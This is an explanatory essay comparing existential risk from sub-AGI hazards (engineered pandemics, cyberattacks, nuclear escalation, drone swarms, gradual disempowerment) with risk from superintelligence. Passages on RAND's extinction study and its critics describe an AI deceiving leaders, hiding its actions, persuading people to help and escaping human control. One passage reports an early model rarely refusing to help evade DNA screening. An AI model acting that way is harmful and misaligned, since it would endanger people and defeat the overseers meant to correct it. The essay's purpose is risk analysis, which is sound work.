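# Near-term AI hazards, superintelligence, and how an earlier catastrophe changes the risk from AGI

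## The two questions and the terms they need

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems, or the things people do with them, will end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers and the heads of AI companies now discuss this risk openly, but those who take it seriously disagree about where most of the danger lies. Some worry most about systems that exist now or are only somewhat stronger, such as a program that helps a terrorist design a virus or one that breaks into the controls of a power grid. Others worry most about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, which might escape human control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 guide for general readers, describes two broad paths to catastrophe: people turning very powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. This division is slightly different,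 since people could also misuse a superintelligence, and a weaker system could also escape control.

One question, then, is which kind of AI poses the greater existential risk, the weaker systems or superintelligence.

The other question is whether an earlier catastrophe should lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance that a machine able to match skilled people at intellectual work, or its successors, will destroy humanity. Suppose a nuclear war, a pandemic or a disaster caused by weaker AI wrecks much of the world before anyone has built such a machine, leaving the laboratories and chip factories destroyed or idle. The overall probability that the machine destroys humanity can fall, because it may never be built. But the probability that it destroys humanity if it is built can stay the same, because the catastrophe has done nothing to make it safer.

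### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. For example, a firm could use a single AGI system as its accountant, lawyer or software engineer, and the system would learn each job the way a capable new hire does.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar elsewhere, at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, got 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these totals are mainly of historical interest, and the scores for individual abilities are more useful. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new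 memories over the long term. A system can fall well short of AGI and still be better than almost everyone at particular tasks, including dangerous ones.

Some researchers think the concept of AGI is a mistake. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, so "as good as a human" is a poor standard of generality, and that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. The paper favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Its objections to AGI as a scientific idea are fair, but questions about risk can use a rougher definition, as long as observers could mostly agree on whether somebody had built AGI. Without that agreement, a probability "given AGI" means little. Some cases will still be hard to classify, such as a system that did brilliant research but forgot everything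 overnight, so every estimate that mentions AGI is a little imprecise.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans, or human organisations, at nearly all intellectual work. A system would qualify if it outdid the best biology laboratories, diplomats and military planners at their own work. A chess program doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system "Recursive AI" if it can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, with each generation producing a markedly better one. They think such a system could lead to superintelligence.

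### Existential catastrophe, global catastrophe, risk factor

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) illustrates the second kind with a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and watches everyone so closely that nobody can rebel or escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people die. Most of humanity's potential was lost when the regime took hold, but a definition limited to extinction would count only the volcano as the catastrophe.

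Cotton-Barratt and Ord then alter the story so that a slight chance of escape remains. Nobody could know until the end whether the loss was permanent, which makes it hard to apply any definition that requires permanence, including the well-known one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under that definition the regime is an existential catastrophe from its first day, and a later escape is a separate and extremely lucky event.

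The proposal is neat, but it has a drawback for disasters that might or might not be recoverable. A nuclear war with a 60% chance of permanent collapse would already count as an existential catastrophe, even in the futures where the survivors rebuilt everything. Requiring permanence separates how much damage the war did from whether anyone ever repaired it, and the second question matters a great deal when AGI could be developed after the rebuilding.

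American law defines existential risk more narrowly than either version. The definitions Congress passed in 2022, which appear in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, limit "existential risk" to human extinction, so the inescapable regime would not count. An official using this definition and a philosopher using a broader one could therefore agree about everything that is likely to happen and still give very different figures for existential risk.

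A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation, whether or not the damage is permanent. *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risks have no single, precise definition, and that some global catastrophes would lead to extinction while others would not. A war that killed two billion people would be only a global catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt over the following century, but it would also be an existential catastrophe if they never did. Either kind is an "earlier catastrophe" if it happens before anyone builds AGI, whatever its cause.

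Last, an existential risk factor is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, take the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord and repeat the standard example, a war between great powers. Humanity might survive the war itself with its potential intact, but the fighting could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to spend heavily on inventing worse ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing kinds of AI can also be a risk factor, for instance by contributing to an arms race between states.

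### Why "near-term" is about capability

In ordinary speech, a near-term danger is one that will arrive soon. This usage worked tolerably for AI while everyone assumed that weak systems belonged to this decade and superintelligence to a later one, but it caused confusion even then. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that writers were using the phrase for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The meaning sometimes shifted within a single document. A 2017 careers guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that need much more advanced AI, so a very advanced system that arrives next year fits neither description.

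Such a system is now a realistic possibility, and forecasts of when it will arrive keep changing. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the time of the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The biggest influence on their forecasts was an outside estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.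 Their own most aggressive model, made less than three months earlier, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

They may be wrong again. But anyone who had sorted AI dangers by date, with a cut-off in 2028, would have had to reclassify some of them more than once in a year, even though the dangers themselves had not changed.

Near-term AI hazards therefore have to be defined by capability. They are dangers from AI systems that exist now or fall short of AGI, whatever the year. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two example systems. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure such as energy grids. Either could come before or after AGI. If Pandemic AI comes before AGI, it is a near-term hazard even if it arrives in 2060, whereas a superintelligence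 would not be one even if it arrived in 2028.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrow similar terms from the risk researcher Seth Baum, but his depend partly on timing. Baum defines "long-term AI" by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. He defines "near-term AI" as AI that already exists or is under active development "with a clear path to being built and deployed". If a company now has a clear path to AGI, AGI is both near-term and long-term.

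### More certain, worse, or more likely to end everything

When someone calls present-day AI a bigger danger than superintelligence, or the reverse, "bigger" often means more certain. By that measure present-day AI is clearly the bigger danger, because biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars have already hurt people, while no superintelligence exists. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had certainty in mind when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

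It may also mean worse if it happened. A superintelligence that killed everyone would be worse than any breach of privacy, but capability doesn't settle this comparison either. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be just as bad, even if the AI behind it was good only at biology.

For existential risk, the relevant question is instead which danger contributes more to the probability of an existential catastrophe. A danger's contribution is the probability that it happens multiplied by the probability that it then leads to an existential catastrophe. In an invented example, a massive AI-run cyberattack has a 50% chance of happening this century, and one such attack in a thousand would cause a permanent collapse, so it contributes 0.05%. A loss of control over superintelligence has a 5% chance of happening, and one case in four would be existential, so it contributes 1.25%, or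 twenty-five times as much. If one cyberattack in twenty would cause a permanent collapse, the cyberattack's contribution would rise to 2.5% and become the larger of the two, even though its chance of happening and its worst outcome would be unchanged.

This comparison should also include risk factors, which make it harder. A sensible measure of a danger's contribution is how far total existential risk, the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause, would fall without that danger. If a great-power war is certain and raises the total from 10% to 12%, it contributes two percentage points, even if the war itself never destroys humanity. Contributions measured this way needn't add up to the total. Suppose an arms race over weaker AI leads a hurried laboratory to build a superintelligence that kills everyone. Removing either the arms race or the superintelligence would have prevented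 the disaster, so it counts in full against both.

People argue past each other on these points. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for worrying did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who recount the exchange, think the real disagreement was about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem at the time. That question is separate from how much superintelligence contributes to existential risk. Someone might grant that it contributes most and still work on present harms, because she thinks she can do more about them or because she believes the worst-off people alive today have the first claim on her help.

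### Probability with an "if" in it

A woman has a 40% chance of going skiing this winter. If she goes, she has a 5% chance of breaking a leg on the slopes. The 5% is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of one thing given another. The unconditional probability that she breaks a leg on the slopes this winter, which counts the possibility that she stays at home, is 40% × 5%, or 2%. If the snow is poor and her chance of going drops to 10%, the unconditional probability falls to 0.5%, but the conditional probability is still 5% because the slopes are no safer. An insurer selling her a policy in October should care about the unconditional probability, because she may not go, while an instructor who meets her at the top of the lift should care about the conditional one.

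Call an existential catastrophe caused by AGI, or by the superintelligence that follows it, "AGI doom". Its probability has the same structure as the skiing accident:

unconditional risk = P(AGI is built) × conditional risk

P stands for "the probability that". The unconditional risk is the probability of AGI doom across all futures, including those in which AGI is never built. The conditional risk is the probability of AGI doom given that AGI is built. The unconditional risk equals the conditional risk multiplied by the probability that AGI is built, because AGI can't cause doom if nobody builds it. The conditional risk is an average over all the ways people might build AGI, whether carefully or in a panic, this decade or after a long interruption.

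Published estimates often don't say whether they assume that AGI arrives. The usual shorthand, p(doom), doesn't specify this either. It means a person's rough guess at how likely AI is to bring about a catastrophe of this kind. Axios points out that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Forecasts of dates can also depend on assumptions. Lifland and colleagues state that their forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows development down substantially, so a reader who expects governments to step in could accept the whole forecast and still think such AI unlikely in 2027.

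People with very different views can also give the same unconditional figure. Someone who is certain that AGI is coming and thinks it has a 10% chance of ending in doom will put the unconditional risk at 10%. So will someone who thinks there is only a 12.5% chance that humanity ever builds AGI, but an 80% chance of doom if it does.

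## Sudden disasters that AI short of superintelligence could cause

Weaker AI could contribute to several kinds of sudden disaster. The four that get most of the attention are an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack that cuts off power and water, a nuclear war, and mass killing by weapons that choose their own targets. Any of them could be a global catastrophe. Extinction would be much harder to cause, because even the last few thousand survivors would have to die.

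### Biological weapons

AI mainly helps someone trying to make a pathogen by supplying the expertise they need to know what to do and why an experiment failed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. It also describes AI tools trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. Researchers used one to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people.

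AI can also help beginners reach this level, at least in biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave non-experts up to 13 hours with AI models, and the non-experts did better than experts on several tests.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the ordinary internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it, though the AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful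 resource. A pooled analysis suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62.

Hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply, now looks like less of a barrier than some people concluded from this result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a purely computational step, choosing the right materials and a method for combining them. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, which made the laboratory work look like the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked,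 so the success rate in the laboratory may have been as high as 41%, not 21%. The models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Newer models have not had a comparable trial, so the best recent evidence comes from companies and outside testers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra and found it highly capable, but saw no distinct improvement over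 earlier models. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and use filters to block them. These measures help, but they can fail. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI fixed this after SecureBio reported it, and the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. Developers can't fix open-weight models this way, because anyone can download them, run them privately and remove the safeguards.

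The more dependable obstacles are physical. An attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and synthetic DNA, and companies that sell DNA can screen their orders. The laboratory work also has to succeed, though *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Then the pathogen has to spread among people faster than health authorities can contain it. If it does, the attacker has nothing more to do, because each infected person can pass the disease to others.

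An attacker could also be a trained scientist, who would already have many of the skills that the trial's participants lacked. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases Anthropic disclosed in September in which scientists used Claude for research that raised concerns about bioweapons. For the very worst attacks, AI help for trained scientists may matter more than help for amateurs.

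### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

The evidence that AI helps attackers is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, since criminals and state-backed groups already use it in cyberattacks. A typical attacker picks a target, finds a weakness in its software, writes code to exploit it, and then moves through the network to steal or destroy something. AI can help at every stage. Bengio and colleagues cite a November 2025 report by an AI developer that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. When they wrote in February, nobody had reported a real-world attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish. They thought this was mainly because models lost track of long, multi-stage operations.

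Models have become much stronger since then. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, then built working attacks on them. Both GPT-6.2 models have the same rating. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 has the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released by September.

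Causing a national disaster with a cyberattack takes much more than breaking into a computer. An attacker who gets into a power company's office network still has to reach the machines that control the grid, understand that company's particular equipment, and do damage that engineers can't quickly undo. Operators can disconnect systems and run some of them by hand. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws first, although Bengio and colleagues point out that hospitals and power companies, unlike attackers, need to know a tool is reliable before adopting it.

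A global catastrophe would therefore need something like simultaneous attacks on many countries' grids that destroyed equipment faster than factories could replace it. Months without electricity would stop water pumps, refrigeration and fuel deliveries, and an enormous number of people in big cities could die. Such attacks are possible in principle, but finding flaws in a browser is weak evidence that anyone can carry them out. A smaller attack could also be disastrous if it hit a critical system, such as one that warns of nuclear missiles.

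### AI and nuclear war

AI might make nuclear war more likely just by misleading someone who already has nuclear weapons. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways that using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could raise the chance of escalation.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 study by the American research organisation RAND, examines three ways AI could lead to a nuclear launch (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). A government could deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. AI could deceive leaders, either with political disinformation that convinces them they must strike or with false technical data, such as a radar signal showing missiles that don't exist. Or AI could gain unauthorised control through computer networks, if safeguards were weak.

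Of these, deception seems the most worrying for AI well short of AGI, because the AI wouldn't have to defeat the launch safeguards. A president who believed the false signal would have the authority to launch. An AI warning system could have the same effect unintentionally by mistaking a flock of birds for an attack, particularly if the officers on duty had learned to trust it.

RAND researchers who studied how AI might cause a major war concluded that it was unlikely to do so directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, each side fears the other's weapons, and human oversight and crisis-management arrangements add further protection. These are good reasons, but they depend on leaders having time to think and information they can trust. AI that shortened the time or corrupted the information would weaken these protections. The evidence for this route is mostly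 argument, since there has been no nuclear war to study, so "unlikely" is a rough judgment.

### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The fear is that someone could use swarms of them to commit a massacre. A dictator who wants to kill a million people with rifles needs thousands of soldiers willing to shoot, and some may refuse or turn on him. He would need the cooperation of far fewer people if he used autonomous weapons.

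Maas and colleagues consider whether such swarms could themselves cause a global catastrophe, and what barriers and disincentives there are to building them. There is less evidence on this than on biology or hacking, where companies regularly test what their models can do. The largest obstacle is the number of drones needed. If one drone in four killed its target (an invented figure), killing a billion people would take four billion drones. An attacker would have to make and arm them, move them within range of their victims, and protect the factories and bases from anyone trying to stop the attack, whereas a contagious disease needs none of this once it is spreading.

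A state with large factories could still kill an appalling number of people in one country or region. To cause a global catastrophe, it would probably have to be a great power that the other great powers, which have nuclear weapons, couldn't stop.

### What it would take to kill everyone

The RAND study asked specifically about extinction, and deliberately ignored anything less. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains that the team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. The team then tried to prove itself wrong. Vermeer's account appears in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

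The team thought some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and subsequent cold of a nuclear war, even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed off the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. The RAND team could not determine whether they were a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in two million, and it would have to reach people on remote islands who had heard the news and stopped letting boats land. The team thought somebody could probably design a combination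 of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, but the attacker would still have to find and kill the communities that had cut themselves off.

The third scenario, extreme warming caused by industrial gases, doesn't appear on most lists of AI dangers. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could heat the earth until nowhere was habitable. RAND accepted this as a true extinction threat but could not say what AI would contribute, which weakens the case for treating it as an AI threat. Producing that much gas would require manufacturing on a huge scale, sustained while inspectors and atmospheric scientists failed to notice or to act.

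According to the study, an AI trying to cause extinction would need all of the following:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it were dead

The last of these is especially hard for present systems. A pandemic that killed most power-station workers would soon shut down the data centres, and the AI could no longer pursue the survivors on islands. Human attackers could supply the objective and do some of the physical work, but they would also struggle to kill the remaining survivors.

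RAND didn't examine cyberattacks or drone swarms as separate routes to extinction, but the same reasoning applies. Humanity lived without electricity until the nineteenth century, and some people barely use it now, so even a permanent worldwide blackout would leave many alive. To kill everyone, a drone swarm would have to find every person, and somebody would have to keep it charged and repaired while it did.

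These methods are more dangerous when combined. According to the study, a pathogen might not have to be more than 99% lethal if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at places where survivors had gathered. A small, impoverished population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. So a scenario that leaves survivors may still end in extinction or permanent collapse.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control of the world would have no reason to hurry. It could set one part of the population against another, have people build weapons on a false pretext, and take as long as it liked to kill the remaining people. This would be right if humanity had permanently lost control, and RAND's difficulty with isolated survivors would largely disappear. But the objection assumes that the AI has already defeated every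 government and can keep them from regaining power, which would require superintelligence or something close to it. The objection is therefore a good reason to fear superintelligence, but it mostly doesn't affect RAND's reasoning about weaker systems.

### Small groups with obedient AI

"Asymmetric AI risk" is the risk that a small group uses obedient AI to kill most or all other people. Most worries about extinction from AI involve a system that disobeys, but making AI more obedient wouldn't reduce asymmetric risk and might make the group more effective.

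One commenter in an online debate about this idea rates the danger about equal to that of misaligned superintelligence, whose goals would conflict with ours. In his scenario, specialised AI no more versatile than an insect runs the whole chain of production, from mines to robot factories. The few people who own it no longer need workers, and come to see the unemployed majority as a drain on resources and a possible source of revolt. The owners could then get rid of these people slowly, by discouraging births, or quickly, with an army of drones. He expects this kind of danger to dominate for a long time because he thinks current methods will automate much of the economy but not lead directly to superintelligence. He also expects at least one more "AI winter", a period in which progress and funding dry up, before superintelligence arrives.

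The usual reply is that the period would be short. AI capable enough to give a small group power over everyone else would also be useful for building better AI, and the group would have strong reasons to use it that way. Superintelligence would soon follow, and the group might then lose its power.

If the disaster depends on robot factories, there is a strong objection that superintelligence would probably arrive before the owners of a half-built robot economy had enough drones. Replacing the world's mines, factories and lorries takes years even with excellent software, whereas AI research needs mostly computers. The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues leaves little room for a long AI winter, and OpenAI has already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement.

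The reply is much weaker against biological weapons. A pandemic could do its damage in months, so a short period of danger would be long enough. The AI involved also doesn't have to be good at AI research. A group with no interest in building superintelligence could use a tool that designs proteins, which can't write a better version of itself.

Superintelligence wouldn't necessarily end the danger of misuse either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* gives the example of people using aligned AI to wage a war destructive enough to cause extinction. An obedient AI is dangerous at any level of capability if the person giving it orders wants to kill many people. But such a war would be part of the risk from superintelligence, so it can't also be counted as a near-term hazard.

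Rating the two dangers as equal still seems too high if the question is existential risk. Most people who would kill billions to gain power want to survive, so they would avoid a weapon that might kill everyone. Their crime would be an existential catastrophe if they then set up a permanent tyranny, but they might instead fall out with one another, lose power, or die and leave successors who rebuilt a decent world. People who want everyone, including themselves, to die are rarer and have more trouble recruiting chemists. The commenter himself thinks the world's elites mostly compete with one another, which makes a joint plan to exterminate everyone else less likely.

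### Which of these could cause extinction

Of the four routes, only biological weapons could plausibly kill everyone without superintelligence, and even they would probably leave survivors. A nuclear war, a worldwide cyberattack or a war fought with drone swarms could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but killing the rest would require some additional cause. A plot using heat-trapping gases could kill everyone without another cause, but it is hard to see why AI short of superintelligence would make such a plot much more likely.

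Anthropic's distinction between known and new weapons is especially important for extinction risk. Past plagues have killed huge numbers of people without coming close to ending the species, so an amateur who copied a known pathogen might cause a global catastrophe but would be very unlikely to cause extinction. To cause extinction, someone would have to create a pathogen far worse than any known disease, which only rare experts can do at present. If an AI could do these experts' work, extinction from a biological attack would become a more serious possibility, even if the AI were mediocre at everything else.

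## How present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe

Some researchers argue that smaller harms from weaker AI, most of them already familiar, could combine until civilisation collapses for good or people lose control of it. They therefore think it is a mistake to judge weaker AI only by whether a single attack could kill everyone.

The argument comes in several versions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI makes other dangers, such as nuclear war, more likely. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that harms from AI could weaken society until an otherwise survivable shock destroys it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society because it no longer needs their work. These versions depend on different amounts of AI progress, and the last probably requires AGI.

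### How AI could make known dangers worse

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their argument as a diagram. Current AI is on the left. Known sources of existential risk, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AGI with harmful goals, are on the right. The middle lists the things AI already affects: relations between states, states' relations with their citizens or big companies, cybersecurity, and social media. Arrows show how each could make a catastrophe more likely.

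One path runs through nuclear war and begins with AI increasing the rivalry between powerful states. There is good evidence for this link, since an American government commission warned in 2021 that the country's technological lead was under threat, and China had published a plan for AI development in 2017. The rivalry then has to turn into a war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think an "AI cold war dynamic" could make fighting more likely, but the original Cold War ended without a direct war between the superpowers. Next, one side has to use nuclear weapons, or develop and release biological ones. Some safeguards against this are weak. The treaty banning biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Last, the attack has to cause extinction or permanent collapse, perhaps through a nuclear winter that leads to worldwide famine. The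 RAND team thought some people would probably survive even that.

The risk shrinks along the path because every link is uncertain. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the chance of a great-power war this century by five percentage points, that one in five such wars leads to mass use of nuclear or biological weapons, and that one in twenty of those ends civilisation permanently. This path then adds 0.05 percentage points to total existential risk. Someone who put the last figure at one in two would get 0.5 percentage points, even if they agreed about how much AI raises the chance of war.

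Other paths are shorter. False claims about COVID-19 and vaccines spread widely on social media, where AI chooses much of what people see. A public that distrusts health officials would be worse at containing an engineered pandemic. AI surveillance could help a government become a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe even without a war or plague. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think cybersecurity contributes to existential risk only indirectly, through its effect on relations between states.

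They also count the connections in the diagram and find that tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk, while AI surveillance affects only one. From this they tentatively suggest that relations between states deserve more research. They call such inferences "speculative at best", rightly, because one strong connection can matter more than five weak ones.

### Many small harms and one last shock

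Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence seizes the world's resources to make paperclips. An accumulative catastrophe begins with smaller disruptions that make society less and less able to recover, until another event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh explains the process using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. In a power grid, for example, it could start with the failure of one station. The disturbance spreads as neighbouring stations take on the extra load, and it grows if some of them fail too. Once enough stations have failed, the grid crosses a threshold and goes down, even though the original fault was small. She applies the same reasoning to the economy, politics and the military. A superintelligence could disrupt all three at once. Weaker AI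 systems would each disrupt only some parts, but their effects could strengthen one another.

Her worked example, "the perfect storm MISTER", is named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It takes place in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Every country is busy with its own crisis, so nobody can organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

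Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack the tipping point. In her account, the blackout does so much damage only because society has already lost most of its ability to repair itself, and that loss makes the collapse irreversible. She leaves open where the threshold for such a collapse lies and what warning signs might show that society was getting close to it. The scenario ends with worldwide dysfunction and war, and with irreversible collapse as a real possibility, but it doesn't explain why the survivors would never rebuild.

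She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local problem that soon disrupted economies and daily life everywhere. This is a good reason to doubt that a collapse would stay in one region, but it doesn't show that a worldwide collapse would be permanent. COVID-19 is also an awkward example, because trade and daily life mostly recovered within a few years.

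### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that requires no attack. Their premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. People can influence society deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, but they also have influence because others need their work.

In the economy, much of this influence comes from wages. Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they have jobs. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to workers. If AI did most of the work, most of that money would no longer go to them. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms whose AI made decisions faster. Young people might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would push employers towards AI even sooner.

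People might still live comfortably for a while on investments or government payments, even as their share of economic power shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable.

Governments could change in a similar way. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position. It would also need fewer human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

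Culture has also depended on people. Beliefs that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems produced and spread most of the world's ideas, an ideology that was terrible for humans could flourish without many human followers.

Solving one of these problems could make another worse. If the government supported everyone who had lost a job, people would have incomes but would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could spend their AI profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, because strikes, protests and elections could no longer correct it.

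The most doubtful step in the argument is the move from most people losing influence to everyone losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the argument, points out that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are also people. Some politicians, executives and shareholders could become enormously powerful, and they would have good reason to stay in control of AI that obeyed them and told them the truth. The critique's guess is that a future in which obedient AI leaves all humans without power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

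Owning something doesn't always mean controlling it, though. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. But earlier kings resisted losing this power, and their opponents executed one and overthrew another. This suggests that powerful people would notice what AI was taking from them and fight back. If they succeeded, everyone else might be stuck under their rule for good, so the critique affects who we should expect to end up in charge more than how safe we should expect the future to be.

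### Near-term AI or AGI

Gradual disempowerment is mostly a risk from AGI rather than from today's systems. Kulveit and colleagues say it needs no sudden jump in what AI can do, but they expect people to lose their influence because machines will be more competitive "in almost all societal functions", and AI that good would be AGI or very close to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also starts with AI that has general capabilities, which then displaces workers and leaves people without autonomy. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats it as the default outcome as AI develops into AGI and then superintelligence, even if the systems obey their users.

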